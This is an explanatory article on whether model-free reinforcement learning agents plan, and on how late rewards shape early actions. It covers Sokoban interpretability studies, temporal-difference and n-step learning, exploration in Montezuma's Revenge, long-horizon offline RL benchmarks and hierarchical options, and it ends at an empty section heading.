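# Long-Horizon Planning and Multi-Stage Strategies in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents

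## What would it mean for a model-free agent to plan?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, usually a neural network, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what happened, and gradually changes to collect more reward. In the model-free kind, the designers neither supply a description of how the environment works nor train a separate component to predict it. Such agents still solve puzzles in which one early mistake ruins the outcome many moves later, and they carry out strategies whose opening steps earn no reward by themselves. Researchers disagree about whether these agents plan or have just learned very good habits. Most of the evidence comes from small puzzles and games, where an experimenter can observe everything that happens. Language models trained by reinforcement learning are the newest case.

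An agent is trained in a small world with a key in one room, a corridor, and a locked door at the far end. Only the treasure behind the door earns reward. After enough training, the agent walks to the key, picks it up, crosses the corridor, opens the door and takes the treasure. An onlooker will probably say that it fetched the key in order to open the door. What would have to be true for the onlooker to be right?

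To say that the treasure hunter fetches the key in order to open the door is to make a claim about its reasons. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a formal account on which an agent intends an outcome when that outcome provides its reason for choosing its policy. This suggests testing the treasure hunter by leaving the door open and seeing whether it still fetches the key. If it does, opening the door was not the reason. But an agent that ignores the key might just be following a habitual rule about open doors. The test shows what the behaviour depends on but not how the agent arrives at it, which is the subject of most of the argument about planning.

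### States, rewards and values

At each time step the environment is in some state, which here means where the agent stands, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. The agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward comes back (zero, on most steps). What training tries to increase is the return, the sum of all rewards from a given moment on, with later ones counting for less:

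Gₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward's weight is multiplied by γ for each step of delay. An agent with γ near 0 places almost no value on picking up a key that leads to reward only later, while for an agent with γ near 1, treasure at the end of a long corridor still counts almost in full.

A policy maps what the agent has observed to a probability for each available action. A value function estimates the expected return from a given situation onward if the agent keeps following its current policy. In symbols, v(hₜ) = E[Gₜ | hₜ], where hₜ is the history of observations up to time t, Gₜ is the return from time t onward, and E is the expected value.

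A learned value function can make an agent look as if it is planning. After training, "holding the key" can have a high value even if the agent was never rewarded for picking up a key. A policy that favours moves toward high-valued situations will then head for the key without representing the door at all. The agent's foresight is all contained in a single number learned during training, and the agent does not look ahead when it chooses an action.

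### What "model-free" leaves open

"Model-free" describes how an agent was built and trained. Thomas Bush, who led one of the main experiments in this area, defines an explicit world model in his blog post *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* as anything designers introduce to approximate the environment's dynamics. This includes a simulator the agent can query and a network whose architecture imitates a planning algorithm operating on a model. But Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, call such networks model-free as long as their training is model-free.

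Neither usage determines what a network learns. A network may learn to predict its surroundings simply because doing so helps it earn reward. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that "world model" has become an ambiguous term that covers video generators, learned simulators and other things, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model.

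*General agents contain world models* (2025) considers agents that are given goals in a fully observed environment, such as steering it into a desired state. It proves that if an agent stays within some bounded distance of the best possible performance on a sufficiently diverse set of these goals, it must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. Someone who knows the agent's policy and goals can extract that model. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to partially observed, stochastic environments.

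The theorem does not apply to the treasure hunter, because an agent with one goal for its whole life does not meet the diversity condition. Also, even if an outsider can extract information from a policy, the agent may not consult that information when choosing. Similarly, one could reconstruct much of a bus timetable from the habits of a commuter who may never have looked at it. Inspecting a network's weights directly gives stronger evidence. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found parts of a transition model, which maps a position and a move to the resulting position, in the weights of a model-free network that plays a box-pushing puzzle.

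### Planning before a move and planning during training

The dispute over model-free agents concerns decision-time planning, which means choosing an action by forming possible action sequences and evaluating their predicted consequences. MuZero, a game-playing system, does this by running a tree search through a learned model of its environment before each move and picking the action with the best predicted long-run consequences. Dyna, an older design, uses a learned model for background planning, in which simulated experience from the model improves the policy and value function during training.

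In a system with an explicit model, the model and the planner are separate parts. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the world model descriptive, since it predicts how states evolve under actions, and the planner normative, since it chooses actions to serve an objective. The planner queries the model, and an engineer can count the queries. For example, RP1, the learned planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), simulates nine futures per decision, while its strongest competitor simulates 9,000. A model-free agent has no such boundary where queries could be counted. If it plans, it does the predicting and the choosing somewhere in the same set of weights, with no labels to distinguish them.

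### Rival definitions

Many textbook definitions of planning are mechanistic. Under these definitions, an agent plans if it uses a model to consider possible future situations and choose a suitable sequence of actions. If the model must be explicit, model-free agents cannot plan, and no experiment could show otherwise.

Guez and colleagues resisted this. They asked what one should make of a deep network that had learned, from examples, to emulate a planner with near-perfect fidelity. Would a definition that excluded it be a good one? Their own approach was openly behaviourist, and they looked for effects that planning ought to have:

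- A planner should generalise to layouts it has never met. It can work out an answer for the position at hand, where an ordinary network has to predict accurately across an enormous space of positions.
- It should learn from fairly little data, on the thought that the rules of chess are easier to pick up than the worth of every chess position.
- It should do better with more thinking time. In practice, the experimenter holds the agent still for a few steps at the start while its network goes on computing, with nothing new to see.

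Anyone can run these tests on any agent, but an agent might pass them without planning. A good simple rule also generalises. A benefit from extra thinking time seems harder to explain without planning, but it could arise if information spreads through the network only a few squares per round of computation. Extra rounds would then help the agent apply a rule that depends on distant parts of the board, even if it never considered a future action.

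In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) again define planning by its mechanism, but without requiring an explicit model. They consider an agent to be planning if it forms plans (sequences of potential future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts, regardless of how it makes the predictions. They call this definition pragmatic, and it is close to older ones. Classical AI treated planning as the search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and neuroscientists have defined it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes.

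The requirement that a plan influence the agent's actions rules out forecasts that only look like plans. A network could choose every move by reflex and separately forecast its own behaviour, perhaps because the forecast helps it estimate value. The forecast would look exactly like a plan to anyone reading the network's internals, but deleting it would not change the agent's route.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about the evaluation condition. Bush and colleagues accept signs that an agent avoids or improves bad plans as evidence of evaluation. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish more sharply between having a plan and searching for one. They define a plan as a sequence of actions, perhaps abstract ones, that the agent intends to take. A search algorithm considers many plans, evaluates them by their predicted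 outcomes and picks the best. An agent can therefore have a plan without having searched for it. This matters because a search gets better the more plans it can evaluate and, with enough computation, handles unfamiliar problems very well. An agent that produces its plans another way may not have these advantages. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues were confident that the network they studied had a plan and acted on it, but they could not rule out that multi-step heuristics had produced the plan.

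A learned heuristic is a rule that links features of the current situation to an action without considering what will follow. Look-ahead falls between heuristics and full planning, and is any internal computation about specific future moves or states that influences the current choice. For example, an agent may look ahead to one critical square without considering the rest of the route.

### Four ways to fetch a key

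Four imaginary agents all fetch the key, cross the corridor and open the door. In the original room, they take exactly the same steps.

| How the agent chooses | Deliberates with an explicit model? | Behavioural signs, as in Guez and colleagues | Conditions of Bush and colleagues | Plan or search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: without a key, walk to the key; with one, walk to the door | No | May generalise to new layouts; gains nothing from extra time | Fails: forms no plan | Neither |
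| Stored route: recognises the room, recalls the whole route and follows it | No | Generalises badly; gains nothing from extra time | Fails: evaluates nothing | Plan without search |
| Redrawn route: sketches a path to the treasure, detects that the locked door blocks it, redraws it through the key | No | Should show all of them | Meets all of them | Plan; search only if it compares several candidates |
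| Model query: simulates many action sequences in a learned model and takes the best | Yes | Should show all of them | Meets all of them | Both |

People disagree about whether the agent that redraws its route is planning. It is not planning under the strict mechanistic definition, but it is under Bush and colleagues' account. The fixed-rule agent raises a different problem, because it could generalise well, which is one of the behavioural signs of planning, with nothing inside it that anyone would call a plan.

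An observer can tell the four apart by their behaviour only if the room changes. If the room gains a second door that leads nowhere, and each key works only once, the fixed rule may use its key on the wrong door and the stored route no longer fits, but an agent that checks consequences may notice that the second door would waste its key. Guez and colleagues used a similar test, Boxworld, in which the agent opens coloured boxes with single-use keys to get more keys, and opening one wrong box can leave it stuck.

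### Sokoban

Most of the research uses the puzzle Sokoban, in which an agent must push every box onto a target square. The grid consists of floor and wall squares, with as many targets as boxes. The usual research version has four boxes in an 8×8 playing area. The agent can move up, down, left or right. If it steps toward an adjacent box, the box moves one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box blocks it, in which case nothing moves. The agent cannot pull boxes.

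Mistakes can be permanent because the agent cannot pull boxes. To move a box to the right, the agent has to stand on its left. A box in the top left corner has walls to its left and above it, so the agent can't stand where it would need to in order to push the box out. Unless that corner is a target, the level is lost. The game gives no signal that this has happened, and the agent can keep moving until the attempt ends at the step limit of around 120 moves.

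Rewards can also favor the wrong move. Bush and colleagues give the agent +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.01 for every step. They also built "Cutoff" levels, in which one box sits beside a target at the mouth of a corridor and a second box and its target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns a point immediately but permanently blocks the corridor. To finish the level, the agent must first push that box out of the way, passing up the immediate reward so that it can reach the far box later.

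Sokoban is also a good test because the agent sees the whole board and nothing happens by chance, so hidden information and bad luck cannot explain a failure. Programs can generate levels in bulk (the standard training set has 900,000), so researchers can test agents on new levels, where memorised solutions don't help. Guez and colleagues also made harder sets by filtering out levels that trained agents could already solve. In the general case Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, so it is very unlikely that any short procedure solves every level. An agent that plays well still may not be planning, because procedures that work on most small levels may well exist, and a network with enough training could find them.

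### Probes and interventions

To tell a recipe from a plan, researchers therefore have to look at the network's activations, the numbers it computes between observation and action. A probe is a small classifier or regression that they train separately to predict a chosen quantity from those numbers, such as whether the treasure hunter will later pass through the door. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the Sokoban board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. They also trained matching probes on the picture of the board alone, to check that the network rather than the probe was doing the forecasting.

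A causal intervention changes an agent's activations to test whether its behaviour changes as predicted. If a probe has found the activations that represent "take the short path", then overwriting them with those for "take the long path" should make the agent take the long path. Probes need this check because they can detect activity that merely accompanies a plan. In their 2025 study of a Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes had put some of their weight on such activity, and that editing the parts of the network that carry the plan steered the agent more reliably than editing along the probes' learned directions.

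## How does a late reward shape early actions?

The treasure hunter receives no reward until its last action, but training still changes its first action. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions contributed to a later reward. In the standard solution, the agent learns to predict its reward and then learns from changes in its predictions.

### One state per episode

Temporal-difference (TD) learning revises the value of a state as soon as the agent has left it. Textbooks such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) give the one-step update, which in the notation used so far is

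V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[Rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

V(sₜ) is the current estimate for the state the agent was in, Rₜ is the reward for the action it took there, and V(sₜ₊₁) is the estimate for the state it reached. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity in brackets is the TD error, the gap between the old estimate and one that includes a step of real experience. The update uses only the step the agent has just taken, so it needs no model of the environment.

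Suppose the treasure hunter's world has four states: start, holding the key, at the door with the key, and door open. One action leads from each state to the next, and the last action, taking the treasure, earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 1, so each update replaces the old estimate. All estimates begin at 0, and the agent updates the states in the order it visits them.

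In the first episode, the agent updates the first three states from successors still worth 0, so their values don't change. When it then takes the treasure, the value of "door open" rises to 1. In the second episode, the value of "at the door" becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The start state first gains value in the fourth episode.

| After episode | Start | Holding the key | At the door | Door open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
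| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

A fifth episode changes nothing, because every TD error is now 0. The slow pace comes from the order of the updates. If the agent stored its first episode and replayed it from the last step to the first, one pass would produce all four values.

Suppose the agent can also wander for a step at the start and end up where it began. Wandering is worth 0.9 × 0.729 ≈ 0.656 and picking up the key is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so an agent that compares the two picks up the key. The key has become a subgoal, an intermediate state worth reaching because it makes a later reward attainable, although the agent has no explicit label for it. If someone removes the treasure, the agent's value for holding the key stays at 0.81 until more episodes lower it, starting from the end of the chain nearest the treasure.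 An agent that checked consequences before acting could ignore the key as soon as it learned that the treasure was gone.

### Faster credit, noisier estimates

An agent can carry credit back faster by waiting a few steps before it updates. The n-step return adds up n real rewards and only then falls back on an estimate:

G⁽ⁿ⁾ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

With n = 2, the value of the treasure hunter's start state reaches 0.729 in the second episode, and with n = 4 it does so in the first. If n covers the whole episode, the target contains no estimate, and the method is Monte Carlo learning, which fits values to the observed returns.

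*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a full return is correct on average but has high variance, since it sums random rewards over a whole trajectory. A one-step target contains only one random reward and one random transition, but it relies on an estimate that may be wrong. Suppose the lock jams at random in half of all episodes. The return after picking up the key is then either 0 or 0.729, although the agent did the same thing each time. A one-step update avoids most of this variance because the value of the next state already averages over past jams.

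Eligibility traces remove the need to choose a single n. Each state has a trace, a number that rises by 1 when the agent visits the state and is multiplied by γλ at every later step. Each TD error changes every state's value in proportion to its trace. Setting λ = 0 gives the one-step method, and λ = 1 gives Monte Carlo returns. With λ = 0.5, the treasure hunter's first success raises the four values, from last to first, by 1, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.09, so even the start state's value rises slightly after one success.

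Many agents also train a policy directly. The basic policy-gradient update is

θ ← θ + α Âₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where θ stands for the network's weights and π(aₜ | sₜ) for the probability the policy gave to the action the agent took. The gradient ∇θ log π points in the direction that makes this action more likely. Âₜ, the estimated advantage, is how much better things went than the value function predicted. If it is positive the action becomes more likely, and if it is negative, less.

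If the raw return replaced Âₜ, one successful episode would reinforce every action the agent took in it, including any pointless turns in the corridor, and it would take many more episodes to separate the useful actions from the rest. Language models rewarded only for a final answer have this problem over thousands of words of text.

Generalised advantage estimation, the technique in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), applies the decaying weights of eligibility traces to the advantage:

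Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Each δ is a TD error. A λ near 1 lets late TD errors affect the updates to early actions but adds noise, while a λ near 0 relies more on the value function. Even with λ = 0, the treasure hunter's policy gets useful feedback long before the agent reaches the treasure. In the third episode, crossing the corridor takes the agent from a state with value 0 to one with value 0.9, producing a TD error of 0.81. The policy changes as if crossing the corridor had given a reward of 0.81.

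### How far back credit can reach

Discounting limits how much a distant reward can matter. A reward loses half its weight after h steps, where γʰ = 1/2. Taking logarithms gives h ln γ = −ln 2, so

h = ln 2 / (−ln γ)

The half-life, the delay at which discounting halves a reward's weight, is about 7 steps for γ = 0.9, 69 steps for γ = 0.99 and 693 steps for γ = 0.999. OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, trained with a half-life of several minutes of play.

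Rewards beyond the half-life still count, but nearer rewards outweigh them more easily. Suppose an agent can have 1 point now or give it up for 10 points later. Waiting is better only if 10γᵗ is more than 1, where t is the delay in steps. The agent should wait at most 21 steps if γ = 0.9 and at most 229 if γ = 0.99. The Cutoff levels in Sokoban present this kind of choice.

Raising γ also shrinks the penalty for wasting a step. A wasted step multiplies the eventual reward by γ, so it reduces the state's value by a fraction 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, a step spent wandering instead of picking up the key loses a tenth of the value, but at γ = 0.999 it loses only a thousandth. An error of one per cent in the network's value estimates may hide a difference that small.

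In recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from step to step, gradients flow back only through a fixed window during training, often a few dozen steps, because the computer has to store every intermediate result. A reward 500 steps after the key is far outside a 20-step window. Credit still reaches the key because the target at the end of the window includes the estimated value of the next state, which reflects the rewards that tend to follow. One-step TD, the extreme case, uses only one step at a time and still produced all four values in the table.

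A value function helps an agent learn early actions more than it helps it learn what to remember. Suppose an agent sees the colour of a key only at the start, and that colour determines which of two doors it should open 500 steps later. The network has to store the colour, but no gradient from the door choice reaches the step where the colour must be stored. The value function helps only if the network happens to retain the colour long enough for value estimates at intermediate steps to depend on it.

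### Rewards the agent never finds

These methods have no effect until the agent has found the reward at least once. If a task has k stages and the agent gets through each by chance with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.1, the agent completes a four-stage task on average once in 10,000 attempts and a ten-stage task once in 10 billion. If it could master each stage before moving to the next, it would need only about k/p attempts, or 40 for the four-stage task.

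The historical test case is the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the steps to the first reward: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy, climb another ladder and take a key. DQN (deep Q-network), which uses one-step TD to estimate the value of each action, scored 0 after 200 million frames.

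Poor exploration is not the whole problem, because even a random agent sometimes reaches the first reward. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) points out that such an agent finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. The first reward was probably too rare to learn from, and the agent reached later rooms even less often.

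Novelty bonuses were the first broadly successful remedy. Random network distillation trains one network to predict the output of another, which has fixed random weights. The prediction error is high on screens the agent has rarely seen, so it serves as an extra reward for reaching them. The method assumes that unfamiliar screens tend to be on the way to points. This holds fairly well in a game made of many rooms, though the agent also repeatedly jumped back and forth over a moving skull.

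DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) trained a family of policies with different discount factors and different weights on novelty, and a learned selector chose among them during play. It scored above a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. The method relies on novelty leading to reward, and it needed an enormous amount of play.

Go-Explore instead keeps an archive of places it has reached, returns to one of them, and explores from there. This addresses the pᵏ problem directly, because the agent does not have to repeat its earlier luck. In the first paper, *Go-Explore* (2019), the exploration phase averaged 57,439 points without game-specific knowledge. But it ran on a deterministic version of the game and could restore saved positions, which an agent in the physical world cannot do. A second phase then trained a policy on the routes from the first.

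*First return, then explore* (2020) reports scores well above the human world record of 1.2 million. It also describes a version that trains a policy to return to archived places instead of restoring saved positions. That agent learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly. It often reached the treasure room with no lives left, and a bug in the Atari software then blocked the next level, so the researchers ended each episode at the first death.

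### Shaped rewards and curricula

Designers can also pay the agent for progress. A simple bonus for picking up the key is risky, because an agent that can drop the key may pick it up again and again. A safer method gives each state a score Φ and adds this to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When the discounted values of F are summed over an episode, each intermediate state's score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −Φ(start) is left, provided the final state scores 0. Every route from the start therefore gets the same total bonus, so the bonus cannot change which route is best. If holding the key scores 0.5 and not holding it scores 0, picking it up gives a bonus of 0.45. Dropping it on the next step gives −0.5, which is −0.45 after discounting, so picking up the key and dropping it again adds nothing to the total.

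Sokoban comes close to this form because it gives a reward for pushing a box onto a target and an equal penalty for pushing it off. This stops an agent from collecting points forever with one box. However, the agent keeps its points if an attempt ends with the level unsolved, so the rewards don't cancel. In a Cutoff level, the agent can therefore earn a reward for the push that makes the level unsolvable.

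The TD error is the reward plus γV(s′) − V(s). This difference is the shaping term F, with the value function V as the potential Φ. A learned value function therefore serves the same purpose as a shaped reward, but nobody has to design it.

A curriculum changes where the agent begins or how hard its tasks are. The treasure hunter might start at the open door, then in front of the locked door, and later at the beginning of the room. Each new start is one stage away from states whose value the agent has already learned, which reduces the number of attempts needed from 1/pᵏ toward k/p. Go-Explore's second phase does this by starting the agent near the end of a recorded route and gradually moving the start earlier.

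Both methods put the designer's knowledge of the stages into training. If an agent learns to fetch keys when trained with a bonus for them, this does not show that it could discover the value of keys from the treasure reward alone.

### Errors over thousands of steps

The values in the four-state chain were exact. With neural networks, each estimate is slightly wrong, and its error carries over into the next one. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether enough data would fix this. They used offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, so exploration could not be the cause of failure. Simulated robots had to cross a giant maze, solve button puzzles or rearrange eight cubes, and the datasets held up to a billion steps, about 1,000 times the usual size.

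None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all of them failed completely on the eight-cube task. Performance often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. Using networks up to 35 times larger improved performance on some tasks, but not enough to master them.

To find the cause, Park and colleagues built a "combination lock", a line of up to 4,096 states with two actions in each. The right action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the beginning. They compared DQN with one-step targets against DQN with 64-step targets. Both had similar TD errors, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true ones, and the gap grew with distance from the goal. Small TD errors can add up to a large error in value. If every estimate is 0.01 higher than its successor implies, the first value is off by about 5 after 512 steps.

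Longer targets also helped on the robot tasks, as did splitting the policy into one part that proposes subgoals and another that reaches them. SHARSA, which does both, was the only approach with non-trivial success on all four tasks, though it mastered none of the hardest ones. But when the data come from a different policy, n-step targets make it unclear which policy the learned values describe, as Chung, Lee and Oh (2026) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*. They address this by training an explicit model that predicts states many steps ahead, so their method is not model-free.

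Another approach shortens the chain of estimates. In a deterministic world where the agent only has to reach a goal, the value of a goal d steps away is γᵈ. Distances along a route add, so the value of going from A to C through B is the value of A to B times the value of B to C. An algorithm can therefore join two 512-step stretches into one of 1,024 and reach that length in ten doublings instead of 1,024 single steps. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) made this practical by considering only midpoints that lie on a recorded route. It matched the best n-step method on the long tasks with no need to tune n.

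Transitive RL picks stretches in random order, so it may compute a long stretch from halves it has not yet learned. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, fixed the order. Their method, DCRL, cuts each recorded route in half repeatedly until it reaches single steps, then learns the shortest pieces first. A second objective looks for shortcuts between different routes. They report these success rates, in per cent:

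| Task | One-step TD | n-step TD | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL | DCRL | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in giant maze | 3 | 78 | 79 | 79 | 93 | 42 |
| Button puzzle, 4×5 | 19 | 92 | 47 | 97 | 100 | 90 |
| Button puzzle, 4×6 | 13 | 53 | 37 | 51 | 87 | 55 |
| Four cubes | 20 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 37 | 74 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

When Jeon and Lee reversed the order of learning, so that the longest stretches came first, success in the maze fell from 93% to 18%. A plain curriculum that moved from short stretches to long ones in fixed stages reached at most 39%.

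SHARSA, which uses explicit subgoals, beats every other method in the table on the cube tasks, even though these tasks take fewer steps than the maze. This suggests that distance does not explain all of the difficulty. DCRL also requires a deterministic environment, since values no longer multiply exactly when outcomes are random.

### Joining routes the agent never took whole

Suppose the treasure hunter has two experiences. In one, it picks up the key and crosses the corridor but runs out of time at the door. In the other, it starts at the door with the key and takes the treasure. Monte Carlo learning gives the start state of the first episode a value of 0, since the only episode that began there earned nothing. TD learning passes value back through the state the two episodes share, and after enough replays the start state's value reaches 0.729. Researchers call this stitching, which means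 joining parts of separate experiences into a route the agent has never taken in full, and they have usually credited TD with it.

The argument relies on a shared state. An agent with detailed observations almost never sees the same state twice, so stitching depends on the network treating similar states alike. Monte Carlo methods can benefit from that too. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, using a grid world like Sokoban but with no interior walls and with boxes the agent can lift, so no mistake is permanent.

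In one test, agents that had learned to move boxes from one quarter of the board to a neighbouring quarter had to move them to the diagonally opposite one, a new trip made up of two familiar ones. With one box, DQN trained by TD was nearly perfect, while the Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training. With four boxes, DQN also fell to 0%. Agents often moved one box toward the goal too early, which left the boxes spread over the board in arrangements they had never seen in training.

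In the other test, some boxes began on their targets during training but none did at evaluation, and the agent could solve the task without entering unfamiliar states. Most of the Monte Carlo methods stitched in this test too. One of them did well at moving four boxes after training that required moving only three. A larger value network narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both TD and Monte Carlo methods, and it made more difference than the choice between them.

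This is compatible with the finding that larger networks did not make TD work on long tasks. Larger networks are good at recognising that a new arrangement resembles old ones, which is the difficulty in a small grid, but the difficulty over thousands of steps is accumulated error. The grid-world evidence is also limited to sparse rewards and a few algorithms.

To make stitching more flexible, *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) lets the algorithm choose the length of each joined piece. The algorithm outperformed fixed-length methods across 50 robot tasks.

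Training on distant goals can also make a policy worse at reaching nearby ones. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) gave trained policies nearby subgoals from a perfect planner, so the policies never had to aim far ahead. Policies trained by imitating recorded behaviour still did much worse if their training had included distant goals. The effect was weaker with reinforcement learning, and how much weaker depended on the algorithm.

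Their explanation is that many routes can lead to the same goal. If a robot must place three objects, it may be able to place them in up to six different orders, so the final arrangement gives little indication of which object to pick up next. A policy trained on many such goals comes to respond less to the goal and more to its current surroundings, even when the goal is close. The value function also helps less at long range, because the advantage of any single action shrinks exponentially with distance from the goal. Zhou and colleagues partly corrected the policy's weakened response to goals by training long-range policies to match how strongly a short-range policy responds to its inputs, which raised success across 16 movement and manipulation tasks.

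## Do agents need subgoals built in?

Researchers long expected that an agent would need an explicit hierarchy for long tasks, with one part picking subgoals and another reaching them. Suppose the treasure hunter needs 20 footsteps to fetch the key, 20 to cross the corridor and 20 to get through the door to the treasure. With four directions to choose from each time, the agent faces about 10³⁶ possible sequences of 60 footsteps. If it chose among three ready-made skills instead, one for each stage, it would have only 27 sequences of three to try, and one-step TD would have to carry credit back over three choices instead of 60.

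Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave such skills their standard definition. They call a skill an option, and it has three parts:

- an initiation set, which contains the states where the agent may start the option
- a policy, which picks the actions while the option runs
- a termination condition β, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state

For example, an option for opening doors can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends once the door is open. A single action also counts as an option that lasts one step, so an agent can use the same learning rules to choose between single actions and longer skills.

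*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, points out that single actions are always enough to express an optimal policy, and that restricting an agent to a fixed set of options may rule out the optimal policy. The case for hierarchy is therefore that it helps agents learn a good policy sooner.

### Learning the skills from reward

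If a designer has to write every option, the agent has not found the stages of the task itself. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, showed how to learn options from the task's reward, with the designer choosing only how many there should be. Policy gradients train each option's policy. To learn when an option should end, the method compares carrying on with choosing again:

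A(s, ω) = Q(s, ω) − V(s)

Here Q(s, ω) is the expected return from continuing with option ω in state s, and V(s) is the expected return from picking an option afresh. If A is negative, the update makes the option more likely to end in that state.

This rule is biased toward ending options early. An agent that chooses again can pick the best option available, so V(s) is at least as high as Q(s, ω) and A is never positive. The updates can therefore make an option end sooner but never make it last longer, and over time options shrink toward single actions. Bacon and colleagues countered this by adding 0.01 to A. If the current option has a value of 0.800 and the best one 0.805, this changes A from −0.005 to +0.005, and the agent learns to continue the current option.

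With this correction and eight options, the system beat the original DQN on three of four Atari games. In a grid of four rooms, its options tended to end near the doorways, which a person might also have picked as subgoals. But when Bacon and colleagues gave the system only two options in the submarine game Seaquest, one specialised in moving up and the other in moving down, which is far simpler than a multi-stage strategy.

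*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero et al., 2017) describes two ways in which options learned like this tend to collapse. Either one option solves the whole task, or the agent switches options at every step. In both cases, the agent is effectively following an ordinary non-hierarchical policy. Such a policy can be optimal, so the reward does not discourage either outcome.

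Their own design makes collapse harder. A Manager network sets goals and a Worker network chooses the actions. Each goal g is a direction in a space of internal representations that the Manager learns, and the Worker earns an extra reward for moving in that direction:

r = (1/c) Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), summed over i = 1 to c

In this formula, s is the Manager's representation of the state and c is the Manager's horizon, 10 steps. The cosine is 1 if the agent moved exactly as directed and −1 if it moved the opposite way. The Manager learns separately, from the game's reward. When ten steps turn out better than expected, its goal shifts toward the direction the agent went. If the Manager learned through the Worker's errors instead, its goals could become arbitrary signals with no meaning as destinations. The system far outperformed a standard recurrent agent on tasks that needed long-term credit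 or memory. The agent learns its subgoals, but the designers fixed how far ahead they reach and what form they take.

### Where the advantage comes from

Hierarchical agents have solved tasks on which ordinary agents made almost no progress. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied the reason in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, using four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. One required the robot to push a block aside before it could reach its target. In their main hierarchical agent, a high-level policy chose a nearby position every ten steps and a low-level policy moved the joints to get there.

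Such a hierarchy might make training easier, because credit for a reward has to pass back through fewer decisions and the value of "go two metres left" is easier to learn than the value of a joint torque. It might also improve exploration, because a robot that pursues a random destination for ten steps gets somewhere new, whereas ten random joint movements mostly cancel out.

To separate these benefits, Nachum and colleagues trained an ordinary "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. It chose joint movements directly, but 30% of its training data came from the hierarchical agent's experience. If hierarchy mainly made training easier, the shadow agent should have done worse than the hierarchical one. It did about as well on three of the tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, provided it learned from three-step returns. An ordinary agent that used multi-step returns without the hierarchical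 agent's data made no progress.

Nachum and colleagues then tried to get the same exploration without a hierarchy. In one method, an agent trained on the task took turns acting with an agent trained to reach random positions. In the other, five agents trained on the task, and every few steps one was picked at random to act. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. They concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from exploration, with a smaller part from multi-step returns.

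This result is evidence against the need for a high-level policy that chooses subgoals. Behaviour that lasts for many steps may still help, because both replacements worked better when each agent kept control for a while. Both also needed a separate network for each policy, and one still relied on position goals that the researchers had defined. The experiments did not test whether hierarchical agents can reuse their skills on new tasks.

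### Learning to reach goals without rewards

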